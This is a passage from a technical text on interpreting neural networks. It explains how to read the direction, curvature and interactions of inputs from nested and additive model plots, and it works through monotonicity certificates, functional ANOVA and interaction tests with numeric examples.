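If $h$ is a straight line or a projection, the second term is zero and $g(h)$ has the same type of curvature as $g$, whichever way $g$ slopes. These rules also work for several inputs, and a sum of convex functions is convex. For example, $\exp(x_1^2-x_2)$ is convex because $x_1^2-x_2$ is convex and the exponential is convex and rising. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, $\log(\exp(x)) = x$ is a straight line, although the table doesn't include a concave, rising function applied to a convex one.

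### Several paths

In an xNN or a Kolmogorov-Arnold network, an input can reach the output along several paths. The output's slope with respect to that input is the product of the slopes along each path, summed over all paths. If these products all have the same sign, the total has that sign too; otherwise, its sign depends on their sizes.

The earlier identity $xy=\tfrac14(x+y)^2-\tfrac14(x-y)^2$ has two paths from $x$:

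$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}=\frac{x+y}{2}-\frac{x-y}{2}=y.$$

At $x=0.8$ and $y=0.2$, the first path contributes 0.5 to the slope in $x$ and the second contributes $-0.3$. The output therefore rises with $x$ at a slope of 0.2, although one of the two plots shows it falling.

Ordinary networks have far more paths. In *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2020) trained ReLU networks and proved that their outputs never decrease as certain inputs increase. They multiplied the weights along each path from those inputs to the output. In one network, 42,972 of 100,000 paths had a negative product, even though the output's total slope with respect to those inputs was never negative.

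### The five-input square

Zhang and Apley demonstrate the reading of direction and curvature on

$$f(x)=(5x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5-4.5)^2,$$

where every input lies between 0 and 1. Their algorithm chose the order $x_1,x_5,x_4,x_2,x_3$, and the fitted network had a test r-squared of 99.97 percent.

The first plot shows the output against $x_1$ and $h_1$. Up to scale, $h_1$ is $4.5-x_2-x_3-x_4-x_5$, so the surface is $(5x_1-h_1)^2$, a valley whose floor runs diagonally across the plot. The other three plots show tilted, nearly planar surfaces.

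Write $s$ for the sum inside the square. The slopes are

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}=10s,\qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_2}=2s.$$

For $x_1$, the output reaches its minimum where $s=0$, at $x_1=h_1/5$. Since $h_1$ lies between 0.5 and 4.5, this point is always between 0.1 and 0.9. So as $x_1$ grows, the output always falls and then rises, but the turning point depends on the other inputs.

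Whether the output rises or falls with $x_2$ depends on the side of the valley. When $x_1=0$, $s$ is at most $-0.5$, so the output falls throughout as $x_2$ grows. When $x_1=1$, $s$ is at least 0.5, so the output rises throughout. For values of $x_1$ in between, the direction can depend on the other inputs. For example, when $x_1$ and the other three inputs are all 0.5, the output falls until $x_2=0.5$ and then rises. A reader can work this out from the plots because the slopes in the lower three are constant, so only the slope of the output in $h_1$ can change sign.

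As with the harmonic wave, a partial dependence plot shows little of this. If the inputs are independent and spread evenly, the curve for $x_2$ varies by only 0.25, although raising $x_2$ from 0 to 1 can change the output by up to 8 in either direction.

The curvature doesn't change sign. The outer parabola has a second derivative of 2, and the inner function is linear, with slope 5 in $x_1$ and slope 1 in $x_2$. The second derivatives of the combined function are therefore $2\times5^2=50$ in $x_1$ and $2\times1^2=2$ in $x_2$. The curvature is 25 times as large in $x_1$ because the inner slope is five times as steep and is squared.

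The plots also show where the output is highest. The first plot has two equally high corners, at $(x_1,h_1)=(0,\,1.5)$ and $(1,\,-1)$. The reader can trace the first corner through the other plots. In the second plot, $h_1=1.5$ occurs at $x_5=0$ and $h_2=2$. In the third, $h_2=2$ occurs at $x_4=0$ and $h_3=-0.5$, and in the fourth, $h_3=-0.5$ occurs at $x_2=x_3=0$. So this maximum has all five inputs at 0, and the same steps from the other corner lead to all five at 1. In the formula, $s$ is $-4.5$ at one maximum and $4.5$ at the other, and the output is 20.25 at both.

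Each value here is easy to trace back to its inputs because it is an extreme of a tilted plane, which occurs at only one corner. A value in the middle of a plane occurs along a line, so many combinations of inputs would produce it.

### When the direction has to be right

In some applications, an effect in the wrong direction is unacceptable. Chen and Ye (2023), in *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*, looked for such effects in neural additive models, additive models whose components are small neural networks. They used COMPAS, a dataset of Florida criminal records that is a standard test for predicting who will reoffend. Without constraints, the component for past felonies was 0.41 for one felony, 0.40 for two and 0.37 for three, so the predicted risk fell slightly as felonies increased. In data on 299 heart patients, high blood pressure and diabetes raised the unconstrained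 model's predictions of survival.

Chen and Ye then penalized slopes in the wrong direction and retrained. On COMPAS, the error rate was 33.5 percent with the penalty and 34.1 percent without it, so the problem could not be detected from accuracy.

Readers can also use the plots to compare slopes between inputs. An extra felony should always raise the risk by at least as much as an extra misdemeanor. In an additive model, the smallest slope of the felony curve must therefore be at least as large as the largest slope of the misdemeanor curve. If the felony curve levels off, the misdemeanor curve has to be flat everywhere. The retrained additive model broke this rule, scoring two felonies at 0.37 and one felony plus one misdemeanor at 0.50. Giving the two inputs a joint function fixed this, with scores of 0.54 and 0.53 for the same cases.

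The penalty only checks slopes at a grid of points. Chen and Ye acknowledge that they have no certificate for the gaps between them.

### Networks that are monotone by design

One way to guarantee an effect's direction is to require all the network's weights to be zero or positive and use activation functions that never decrease. The output then can't fall when an input rises. With ReLU activations, the rules in the table also make the network convex, so it can't represent an effect that rises and then levels off. If only convexity is needed, the first layer can have negative weights, as Zimmermann and Loho (2026) note in *Hidden Monotonicity*.

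Training can also enforce monotonicity, and *SMiLE* (2025) presents a method that provably does so over the whole input domain. The guarantee applies only to the network, and the real relationship may be different. In one of the paper's examples, the method fits a rising curve to a function that isn't monotone.

Functions that rise and fall can be written as the difference of two monotone networks, $f=f_+-f_-$. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, use this form to bound the output. If every input lies between its value at a lower corner $a$ and its value at an upper corner $b$, then

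$$f_+(a)-f_-(b)\;\le\; f(x)\;\le\; f_+(b)-f_-(a).$$

This takes only two evaluations of each part, but the bounds can be loose. For example, the tent $1-|x-1|$ on $[0,2]$ takes values from 0 to 1. Writing it as $x-2\max(x-1,0)$ gives bounds of $-2$ and 2, while $\min(x,1)-\max(x-1,0)$ gives $-1$ and 1. No split into an increasing part and a decreasing part gives a range narrower than 2 here, because the function rises by 1 and then falls by 1.

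In tests, these networks had an r-squared within 0.011 of that of ordinary networks. For eight-layer networks with one input, the bounds were about 5 percent wider than the actual range and took 0.2 milliseconds to compute. A slower method was almost exact but took 4.3 seconds. The bounds were much worse for shallow networks, nearly six times too wide with two layers. The bounds limit how far the output can move but don't show which way it moves.

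### Certificates for a trained network

Plots aren't enough to prove that an existing network is monotone. Liu, Han and colleagues show this with a network trained on COMPAS. For one person, they plotted the output against each of the four inputs that should raise the risk, holding the rest fixed, and all four curves looked monotone. But lowering several of these inputs together raised the predicted risk. The network must therefore violate monotonicity in at least one input at values the four plots didn't cover.

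Checking every combination is hard in general. Two inputs are enough to show that a network isn't monotone, but proving that it is monotone requires ruling out every such pair. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) gives a proof of the known result that this problem is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no method can solve it quickly for every network unless P equals NP. The proof turns any logical formula of a standard type into a network. The formula can be satisfied exactly when the network's output falls somewhere as a chosen input rises. For networks with S-shaped activations, the problem is at least as hard as checking general statements about polynomials over all real numbers.

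For some networks, it can still be easy to check that the output never falls as $x_j$ rises. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the slope in $x_j$ is the sum of $a_iw_{ij}$ over the units that are on, where $w_{ij}$ is the weight into unit $i$ and $a_i$ is the weight out of it. Liu, Han and colleagues use an optimization program to find the smallest slope over all possible inputs. If that slope is zero or positive, the output never falls as $x_j$ rises. The program can stop early if it finds a lower bound of at least zero. With 100 hidden units, it took less than 4 seconds.

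For deeper networks, they check two layers at a time. If every pair of layers is monotone, so is the network, but a monotone network can fail this test. They therefore penalize negative slopes during training and increase the penalty until the network passes. On COMPAS, the certified networks were 68.8 percent accurate, compared with 67.3 percent for networks restricted to positive weights. On loan data, the difference was 0.1 percentage points.

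Certifying a single curve can be much simpler. *BernBRS* (2026) does this for networks whose activations are polynomials in Bernstein form, $p(t)=\sum_i c_iB_{n,i}(t)$, where the functions $B_{n,i}$ are never negative on $[0,1]$. The slope is

$$p'(t)=n\sum_i (c_{i+1}-c_i)\,B_{n-1,i}(t),$$

so if the coefficients never decrease, neither does the curve. The reverse isn't true. The cubic with coefficients $0,\tfrac13,0,\tfrac13$ has slope $(2t-1)^2$, which is never negative, but it fails the test.

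The splines in a Kolmogorov-Arnold network can be tested in a similar way. But each of its curves also contains the term $x/(1+e^{-x})$, which decreases when $x$ is below about $-1.28$, so the analyst has to check the whole curve. If every curve is proven to only increase or only decrease, and all the paths from an input agree in sign, then the direction of that input's effect is also proven.

### Provable explanations of additive models

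Each curve in an additive model can be checked separately, which also makes it possible to prove which inputs guarantee a particular prediction. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) look for the smallest such set in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*. If these inputs keep their values, the prediction stays the same however the others vary within a chosen distance.

For example, suppose an applicant's score is 3 points above the threshold for approval, and small changes in four inputs could lower it by at most 4, 2, 1 and 1 points. Fixing the first input isn't enough, since the other three could still lower the score by 4 points. Fixing the first two leaves a possible loss of 2, so the decision is safe. No other set of this size leaves a smaller possible loss, so the analyst only has to sort the inputs by possible loss and fix them from the largest down until the remaining loss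 is less than 3 points.

The method uses a program to prove bounds on each curve's lowest or highest point. It narrows these bounds until it can sort the inputs, then searches the sorted list. On breast cancer data, its explanations contained 4 inputs on average and took 36 seconds. A standard method, which tries to drop inputs one at a time, left more than 16 inputs and took over 10 minutes. On one credit dataset, the new method was slower than the standard one, but its explanations were shorter.

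Bassan and colleagues also tried sampling 1,000 evenly spaced points on each curve instead of using proofs, which is how people usually draw such plots. This took 5 to 7 seconds, but only 31 percent of the resulting explanations on one dataset and 25 percent on another passed a formal check. They point out that sampling can miss a narrow peak or dip. So even a detailed plot of a one-variable curve doesn't prove that the output stays above a threshold.

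### A difference of convex functions

Any trained ReLU network can also be rewritten exactly as $f=g-h$, where $g$ and $h$ are both convex and never fall in any input. Zimmermann and Loho build on earlier versions of this method, which represents every number in the network as a difference $p-q$. At each layer, they split the weights into positive and negative parts, $W=W^+-W^-$, with no negative entries in either, and compute

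$$p_{\text{new}}=W^+p+W^-q,\qquad q_{\text{new}}=W^-p+W^+q.$$

The difference $p_{\text{new}}-q_{\text{new}}$ equals $W(p-q)$, as it should. For the activation, they use the identity

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(p-q)=\max(p,q)-q.$$

Every step now uses only sums with positive weights and maximums, which preserve both convexity and monotonicity.

The rewriting preserves the output, but it doesn't establish the direction of any effect. The tent above, in its first form $x-2\max(x-1,0)$, is already a difference of this kind. Both parts rise, but the tent falls after $x=1$ because the second part is steeper there. Each part can also depend on all the inputs, so a reader can't generally plot it as a curve.

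Zimmermann and Loho use the two parts to make heat maps of the pixels behind an image classifier's decision. Without negative weights, nothing cancels, so the numbers in a deep network become very large. They therefore rescale the calculations and adjust the slopes. On 566 test images, the brightest pixel in their best heat maps for the network VGG16 was on the right object 93.8 percent of the time, compared with 88.7 percent for the best existing method they tested. For another network, ResNet18, the scores were 97.2 and 97.1 percent.

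Monotonicity and convexity probably do not explain the improvement. The best VGG16 result used a shortcut that gives up both properties, although a version without the shortcut still scored 91.2 percent. The score also depends heavily on the adjustment to the slopes. In one comparison, it was 95.6 percent with the best adjustment and 40.1 percent without any.

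## How do the plots show which inputs interact?

The test for whether a level plot reduces to a sum also detects interactions. Each slice of the first plot is a curve of the output against the chosen input, with the latent function held at a fixed value. If the slices differ only by a vertical shift, the chosen input interacts with none of the others, but if they differ in slope or shape, it interacts with the inputs that affect the latent function. In the first plot of the harmonic wave, the slices along the amplitude have different slopes, so the amplitude interacts with the wavelength, the position and the phase.

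Below the first level, parallel slices are not enough. The second plot of the wave is nearly the plane $h_1=x_4+h_2$, with parallel slices. But the output is $x_1\sin h_1$, and a change in the phase $x_4$ moves the wave to a steeper or flatter place, which changes the effect of the position. To see the general rule, suppose $f=g_1(x_1,h_1)$ and $h_1=g_2(a,b)$. Then

$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial a\,\partial b}=\frac{\partial^2 g_1}{\partial h_1^2}\,\frac{\partial g_2}{\partial a}\,\frac{\partial g_2}{\partial b}+\frac{\partial g_1}{\partial h_1}\,\frac{\partial^2 g_2}{\partial a\,\partial b}.$$

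The first term vanishes if the upper plot is straight in $h_1$, and the second vanishes if the slices of the lower plot are parallel. If both conditions hold, $a$ and $b$ do not interact. Even if both fail, the two terms can cancel, which also leaves no interaction.

### Curvature in a shared projection

In a sum of ridge functions, such as an xNN, the interactions depend on the curves and the projection weights together. Let $f=\sum_k g_k(z_k)$ with $z_k=\sum_j\beta_{kj}x_j$. Differentiating with respect to $x_i$ turns each $g_k$ into $\beta_{ki}\,g_k'$, and differentiating again with respect to $x_j$ gives

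$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}=\sum_k g_k''(z_k)\,\beta_{ki}\,\beta_{kj}.$$

A component contributes to this sum only if its curve bends and both inputs have nonzero weights in its projection, so a component with a straight curve creates no interaction among its inputs.

The contributions of different curves can cancel. In the identity $xy=\tfrac14(x+y)^2-\tfrac14(x-y)^2$, each parabola contributes $\tfrac12$, and the total is 1. If we add the parabolas instead of subtracting them, the contributions are $\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$, and the result is the additive function $\tfrac12x^2+\tfrac12y^2$. So when two inputs share several bent curves, a reader has to add up the contributions before concluding that the inputs interact.

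The same reasoning applies to projections in level plots. If $x_i$ and $x_j$ belong to the same projection $v$ and no other, their mixed derivative is $\beta_i\beta_j\,\partial^2f/\partial v^2$, so they interact exactly where the output is curved in $v$.

### Nine inputs in two plots

Zhang and Apley use their nine-input test function to show how to read interactions. Written with a name for the bracket, it is

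$$f=H\,(v_1-0.3)^2,\qquad H=7\exp(-4v_3^2)+v_2-1.5,$$

with the projections

$$v_1=x_7-1.5x_8+0.7x_9,\quad v_2=2x_4-1.5x_5+0.7x_6,\quad v_3=1.5x_1+x_2-2x_3.$$

Two plots show the fit, one of the output against $v_1$ and $h_1$ and the other of $h_1$ against $v_2$ and $v_3$. The fitted weights in $v_1$ are 0.667, $-1.001$ and 0.467, about two thirds of those in the true projection.

In the first plot, the slices along $v_1$ are parabolas of different widths. They are not parallel, so inputs 7 to 9 interact with the other six inputs, all of which affect $h_1$. The slices are also curved, so inputs 7 to 9 interact with one another. Zhang and Apley draw only these two conclusions, but the formula and the second plot show whether the remaining pairs interact. The output is linear in $H$, and $H$ is the sum of a bell-shaped curve in $v_3$ and a straight line in $v_2$. The bell-shaped curve makes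 inputs 1 to 3 interact with one another. Inputs 4 to 6 do not interact with one another because $H$ is linear in $v_2$, and they do not interact with inputs 1 to 3 because the two terms are added.

| Pair of inputs | Number of pairs | Mixed derivative, apart from the two weights | Interact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| two of 7–9 | 3 | $2H$ | yes |
| one of 7–9, one of 4–6 | 9 | $2(v_1-0.3)$ | yes |
| one of 7–9, one of 1–3 | 9 | $-112\,(v_1-0.3)\,v_3\exp(-4v_3^2)$ | yes |
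| two of 1–3 | 3 | $56\,(v_1-0.3)^2(8v_3^2-1)\exp(-4v_3^2)$ | yes |
| one of 1–3, one of 4–6 | 9 | 0 | no |
| two of 4–6 | 3 | 0 | no |

So 24 of the 36 pairs interact. The other 12 are harder to identify from the fitted plots than from the formula, because the plots contain two slight bends that nearly cancel. The bend in the first plot would by itself make inputs 4 to 6 interact with one another and with inputs 1 to 3. Since the fit is so accurate, the second plot must contain small bends and slightly nonparallel slices that cancel most of this interaction. A reader who treats every small departure from a straight line as an interaction would wrongly add these 12 pairs to the list.

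Interactions can help an engineer make a design less sensitive to inputs that can't be controlled. Suppose the engineer chooses inputs 1 to 6, while inputs 7 to 9 vary with something uncontrollable, such as the weather. Zhang and Apley point out that the first plot is nearly flat along $v_1$ when the fitted $h_1$ is about $-1.0$, so the engineer should choose inputs that give this value. In the formula, this corresponds to $H=0$. One way to achieve this is to set $x_1=x_2=1$, $x_4=0.75$ and $x_3=x_5=x_6=0$, which keeps the output very close to zero for any values of inputs 7 to 9. If the function were additive, no choice of the other inputs could reduce its sensitivity to these three.

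### A product inside two parabolas

Vaughan and colleagues gave the xNN a function with one interaction:

$$y=\tfrac12\big(x_1+x_2^2+x_3x_4\big)+\tfrac{3}{10}\,x_5^2+\varepsilon.$$

The six inputs were each spread evenly between $-1$ and 1, and $x_6$ had no effect. The xNN had 20 subnetworks, but only five learned curves that were not constant. One was a straight line, mainly for $x_1$, and two were parabolas for $x_2$ and $x_5$. The last two were also parabolas, each applied to a projection that combined $x_3$ and $x_4$. These inputs had equal weights in one projection and weights with opposite signs in the other. Together, the two curves represent the product $x_3x_4$.

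The mean squared error on new data was 0.0028, and noise accounts for 0.0025 of that. The remaining 0.0003 is about 1 percent of the variance of the product term, so the network had captured nearly all of the interaction.

Vaughan and colleagues also drew one plot per input, with the other inputs held at zero. These plots correctly show a line for $x_1$ and parabolas for $x_2$ and $x_5$, but they are flat for $x_3$ and $x_4$. When $x_4=0$, the product $x_3x_4$ is zero whatever $x_3$ is, and the two parabolas that represent it cancel. The plot for $x_3$ would be a rising line if $x_4$ were held at 1 and a falling line if it were held at $-1$. From the plots by input alone, a reader would conclude that $x_3$ and $x_4$ are as irrelevant as $x_6$. The reader can avoid this mistake by checking the projection weights, since $x_3$ and $x_4$ have large weights in projections whose curves bend.

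### The scale of the output

The interaction in the first worked example disappeared on a logarithmic scale, and the same is true of any product $a(x_1)\,b(x_2)$ with positive factors. For any smooth positive function, the two scales are related by

$$\frac{\partial^2\log f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}=\frac1f\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}-\frac1{f^2}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}.$$

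So if both inputs have an effect at some point, the mixed derivative cannot be zero on both scales there.

Analysts often fit surrogates to the log-odds, but inputs that don't interact on that scale can still interact in the predicted probabilities. Suppose two risk factors each add 2 to the log-odds, with no interaction. For a person who starts at $-4$, the probability is 1.8 percent with neither factor, 11.9 percent with one and 50 percent with both, so the first factor adds 10 percentage points and the second adds 38. For a person who starts at 0, the probabilities are 50, 88.1 and 98.2 percent, so the first adds 38 points and the second adds 10. For a person who starts at $-2$, each adds 38. On the probability scale, the factors therefore reinforce each other for the first person, weaken each other for the second and do neither for the third.

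Some interactions remain after any increasing transformation of the output, because such a transformation never changes which of two outputs is larger. In the xNN example, raising $x_3$ raises the output when $x_4$ is positive and lowers it when $x_4$ is negative, and this is still true of the transformed output. In an additive function, the effect of raising $x_3$ doesn't depend on $x_4$, so no increasing transformation can make this function additive.

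In a nested form $F[a(x_1)+b(x_2)]$, the outer curve $F$ converts the inner sum to the scale of the output. If $F$ is increasing, a reader can describe the inner curves $a$ and $b$ as effects that don't interact on the inner scale, then use $F$ to work out how they change the output.

### One term for every group of inputs

The main alternative to nesting is a flat sum with a separate term for each group of inputs. With three inputs, it is

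$$f=f_0+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+f_3(x_3)+f_{12}(x_1,x_2)+f_{13}(x_1,x_3)+f_{23}(x_2,x_3)+f_{123}(x_1,x_2,x_3).$$

There is one term for each subset of the inputs, so $d$ inputs need $2^d$ terms. With 10 inputs, that is 1,024: a constant, 10 single-input terms, 45 pairs, 120 triples and so on. (The textbook chapter *Functional Decomposition* gives the right total but counts 90 pairs and 720 triples, which treats different orders of the same inputs as different groups.)

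Many sets of terms give the same sum, because we can add any function of $x_1$ to $f_1$ and subtract it from $f_{12}$. Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) picks one set by averaging. The constant $f_0$ is the average output. The term $f_j$ is the average output for a fixed $x_j$, minus $f_0$. The term $f_{jk}$ is the average output for fixed $x_j$ and $x_k$, minus $f_0$, $f_j$ and $f_k$, and larger groups follow the same pattern. If the inputs are independent, the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the variance of $f$.

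For example, if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the product splits into

$$x_1x_2=\tfrac14+\tfrac12\big(x_1-\tfrac12\big)+\tfrac12\big(x_2-\tfrac12\big)+\big(x_1-\tfrac12\big)\big(x_2-\tfrac12\big).$$

The last term accounts for only one seventh of the variance. If the inputs run from $-1$ to 1 instead, both single-input terms are zero and the interaction accounts for all of the variance. The mixed derivative is 1 in both cases. It measures how fast one input's effect changes with the other input, while functional ANOVA measures how much of the output's variation an additive model would miss over a given range.

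The flat form makes it easy to see which inputs interact. Anything that $x_1$ and $x_2$ do jointly, without the others, is in $f_{12}$, and a reader can look at that surface alone. In a nested form, an interaction comes from the bend of an outer curve, which affects every input beneath it. One bend can therefore explain many interactions, while the flat form, which has no hierarchy, needs a separate term for each. The product of 10 positive inputs takes only 11 curves in nested form. For the same product, with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, all 1,024 terms in functional ANOVA are nonzero. The 10 single-input terms and 45 pair terms together account for only half the variance, and the terms for three or more inputs are hard to draw.

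An analyst can measure how much a short flat sum leaves out by fitting one. *midr* (Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa, 2025) describes software for maximum interpretation decomposition, which approximates a trained model's outputs with a sum of terms for single inputs, or for single inputs and pairs. The method looks for the sum with the smallest mean squared error, and it centers each pair term to average zero at every fixed value of either input. It reports the uninterpreted variation ratio, which is 1 minus the r-squared of the fitted sum, or surrogate. For the product of 10 inputs, this ratio would be 80 percent with single-input terms alone and 50 percent with pairs added. The drop shows that pairs matter, and the remaining 50 percent shows that larger groups matter too, so a nested surrogate is worth trying.

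### Differences between four corners

A surrogate can have interactions that the trained network lacks, or miss some that it has. It is therefore worth testing the network directly. The simplest test takes two values of each input, $a$ and $a'$ for $x_i$ and $b$ and $b'$ for $x_j$, holds everything else fixed, and computes

$$\Delta=f(a',b')-f(a,b')-f(a',b)+f(a,b).$$

$\Delta$ is the effect of moving $x_i$ when $x_j=b'$, minus its effect when $x_j=b$. In the first worked example, $\exp(x_1^2-x_2)$, moving $x_1$ from 0 to 1 raised the output by 0.23 at $x_2=2$ and by 1.72 at $x_2=0$, so $\Delta=-1.49$. If the inputs don't interact, $\Delta$ is zero for every choice of corners, but it can also be zero for some choices when they do, so an analyst has to try many.

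Li, Jaekel and Dellen (2026), in *Learning nonlinear interactions and cross-feature couplings with product-unit residual networks*, average the absolute value of $\Delta$ over many choices and compare the result across pairs. One of their tests uses the function

$$y=10\sin(\pi x_1x_2)+20(x_3-0.5)^2+10x_4+5x_5$$

with five additional inputs that have no effect. Only one of the 45 pairs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, truly interacts. An ordinary network had a typical error of 0.17, which corresponds to an r-squared of about 0.999. Yet only 31.0 percent of its total interaction strength belonged to the true pair. The rest was spread over the other 44 pairs, at an average of 1.6 percent each. The true pair still stands out, but a very accurate network can evidently contain many weak interactions that are absent from the data.

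Li and colleagues also trained a network built from product units, which compute

$$\prod_i x_i^{w_i}=\exp\Big(\sum_i w_i\log x_i\Big).$$

Each unit is a small nested additive form. The version with complex-valued weights had less than half the error of the ordinary network, and 60.7 percent of its interaction strength came from the pair of inputs that actually interact.

Mixed derivatives give similar information for smooth networks. *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* (2025) scores each input by averaging the absolute value of its mixed derivative with each other input and adding up the averages. Taking the absolute value prevents cancelling when an interaction is positive in one region and negative in another. However, an accurate network can still have inaccurate derivatives. Adding $0.01\sin(10x)\sin(10y)$ to a function changes its output by at most 0.01 but its mixed derivative by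 up to 1, as much as adding $xy$ would. According to *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (2026), which uses derivative tests to search for formulas, the test for a zero mixed derivative becomes unreliable when second derivatives have errors of around 10 percent. The four-corner difference is safer because the same sine term changes it by at most 0.04.

Mixed derivatives can't reveal interactions in ReLU networks, because these networks are piecewise linear. For example, the mixed derivative of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ is zero everywhere except on the line $x_1+x_2=1$, where it is undefined. But the function is 1 at the corner $(1,1)$ of the unit square and 0 at the other three corners, so $\Delta=1$. One workaround is to replace ReLU with SoftPlus, a smooth approximation. *H-Sets* (2026), which looks for interacting groups of features in image classifiers,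 reports that this produced noisy interaction patterns.

### The quadrilateral loss

Di Cecco (2026), in *The Quadrilateral Loss*, tests one input against all the others at once. The test takes two points $x$ and $\tilde x$ and swaps their values of $x_i$:

$$Q_i=f(x)-f(\tilde x_i,x_{\setminus i})-f(x_i,\tilde x_{\setminus i})+f(\tilde x).$$

If $Q_i$ is zero for every input and every pair of points, the function is additive. To prove this, fix $\tilde x$ at some reference point $c$. Since $Q_i=0$, replacing $x_i$ with $c_i$ changes the output by an amount that depends only on $x_i$. Replacing the inputs one at a time until the whole point has become $c$ therefore shows that $f(x)$ equals $f(c)$ plus one term per input, each depending only on that input.

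Di Cecco also adds a penalty to the training objective, equal to the average of $Q_i^2$ multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. On California housing data with eight inputs, $\lambda=0.1$ reduced the measured interaction by 91 percent and raised the mean squared error only from 0.370 to 0.378. The largest penalty almost eliminated interaction, but the error was 0.470. On a smaller wine dataset, a moderate penalty reduced the error in all ten repetitions, so some of the interactions there came from overfitting.

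These results limit what a scientist can conclude from an interaction plot. The plot may correctly show a strong interaction in the trained network even though a nearly additive network would have predicted almost as well. The size of an interaction is also a poor guide to whether the network needs it. In one run on the housing data, latitude and longitude had the largest interactions early in training, and the penalty cut them more than a thousandfold. Average occupancy had the smallest, which the penalty cut only sixfold. Over 20 runs on four datasets, the rank correlation between an input's early interaction and what remained of it at the end averaged 0.25.

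Di Cecco also drew a slice for each input, with the others held at their averages. As the penalty weight $\lambda$ grew, the slices for median income and house age hardly changed, but those for latitude and longitude changed shape until $\lambda$ reached about 10. Without a penalty, the shape of these two slices depends on where the other inputs are held. A simple way to check for this dependence is to draw several slices for each input, with the others held at different points, and see whether they are parallel.

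### Reading interactions from the network's layers

The tests above use only inputs and outputs. An earlier method by Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, uses the weights. It starts from the fact that inputs can interact only if their paths through the network meet at some hidden unit. In a fully connected network, all paths meet, so the method has to rank the possibilities. At each unit in the first hidden layer, it scores a group of inputs by

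$$\text{strength}=(\text{influence of the unit})\times(\text{average size of the group's weights}).$$

The method calculates a unit's influence by multiplying the absolute values of all the weight matrices above it. The average of a group's weights must be zero if any of them is zero, which rules out the ordinary mean but allows, for example, the geometric mean or the minimum. To avoid checking every possible group, the method considers only the two inputs with the largest weights at each unit, then the three largest, and so on, and adds up the scores across units.

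Tsang and colleagues define a group of inputs of any size as interacting if $f$ cannot be written as a sum of functions that each leave out at least one member of the group. In $x_1x_2+\sin(x_2+x_3+x_4)$, for example, $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ form an interacting triple, and $x_1$ interacts only with $x_2$. Their score can indicate an interaction in an additive function because it ignores signs. In the ridge formula, contributions of $\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$ cancel, but scores based on absolute weights add their magnitudes. Tsang and colleagues recognized that curved single-input effects could create spurious interactions, and tried to absorb these effects by adding a small separate network for each input.

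*NObSP* (Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez, 2026) uses the last hidden layer instead. The network's output is a weighted sum of that layer's units, so it can be studied with linear algebra. For each input, the method runs the network on the data once with all the other inputs set to their averages and once with only this input set to its average, recording the last hidden layer's outputs both times. It then finds the part of the predictions that the first set of outputs can explain and the second cannot. This step, called an oblique projection, stops the method from counting overlapping effects twice. The result is one curve per input and a remainder, which Caicedo and colleagues interpret as interaction.

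They tested the method on a network trained on

$$y=|x_1|+x_2^3+e^{x_3}+\sin(2x_4)$$

with an irrelevant fifth input and a little noise. The curves matched the true components with an average r-squared of 0.989, compared with 0.966 and 0.922 for KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients, two standard methods for scoring each input's contribution to a prediction. But the curves together explained only 97.5 percent of the variance in the network's output, although the true function has no interactions. The remainder must therefore come from spurious interactions in the network, errors in the method, or both. This test can't show whether the remainder would reveal a real interaction, and even if it did, it would not identify the inputs involved.

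### Products in place of sums

Liu and Hiabu (*Beyond Additive Decompositions*, 2026) argue that when interactions are strong, the basic pieces should be multiplied instead of added. Their example is $x_1^2x_2(1+x_3)$, where the inputs are independent and $x_3$ averages $-1$. Since $1+x_3$ averages zero, the partial dependence curve and the single-input functional ANOVA term for $x_1$ are both flat, even though $x_1$ strongly affects most individual outputs. A product keeps the parabola $x_1^2$ as one of its factors.

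Their model, Tensor Separation Learning, adds up several stages, each of which is a difference of two products:

$$\hat f(x)=\sum_{\ell}\Big[\lambda_+^{(\ell)}\prod_j m_{+,j}^{(\ell)}(x_j)-\lambda_-^{(\ell)}\prod_j m_{-,j}^{(\ell)}(x_j)\Big].$$

All the factors are positive, so a higher factor always makes its product larger. Each product's partial dependence curve is the factor multiplied by a positive constant. Plotting the two products separately therefore keeps them from canceling and reveals the parabola in the example.

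A product of positive factors is the exponential of the sum of their logarithms, so this model is still a nested additive form, with exponentials as the outer curves. It suits functions that are additive on a logarithmic scale, and one of the 27 datasets in the study, on social mobility, is known to have this structure. The model's typical error on that dataset was 9.5, compared with 17.7 for the best tree-based model and 7.7 for an older method based on products.

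The most accurate readable model was one of the two product-based methods on 18 of the 27 datasets, and a flat model with terms for single inputs and pairs on 5. The comparison somewhat favors products because each product-based method had at least two settings, while the flat model had one. Each result also comes from a single split of the data.

Multiplying curves can also create false peaks. On the California housing data, the first stage has peaks at the longitudes of Los Angeles and San Francisco and at the latitude of the Bay Area. The product of these curves predicts a high price wherever a longitude peak crosses a latitude peak, including a place in the inland desert. The second stage has to subtract the excess, so a reader who looked only at the first stage would wrongly conclude that houses in the desert are expensive.

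## Do the same data or the same network always give the same parts?

Both the same data and the same network can give different parts. One function can have many decompositions, so two analysts can draw different curves for the same network and both be right. Their curves will still agree on how each input affects the output. Two fits to the same data can also produce different functions, which may disagree about the effect of each input, and at most one of them is right about cases the data don't cover.

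### Different curves for one function

Take a single sum inside an outer curve, $f(x)=g\big(\psi_1(x_1)+\cdots+\psi_d(x_d)\big)$. We can add a constant $c$ to one of the inner curves if the outer curve subtracts it again:

$$\psi_1\to\psi_1+c,\qquad g(u)\to g(u-c).$$

We can also multiply all the inner curves by any nonzero number $a$ if the outer curve divides by it:

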